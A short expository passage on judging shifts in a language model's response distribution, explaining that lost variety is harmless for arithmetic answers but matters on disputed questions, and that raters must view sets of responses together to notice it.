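These checks show how the distribution changed, but people have to decide whether they wanted the change. Losing variety is harmless if every response to an arithmetic problem gives the correct answer. It matters more if a model's responses to a disputed question used to present several views and now all present the same one. Raters can judge that only if they see a set of responses together, because each response may be reasonable by itself.
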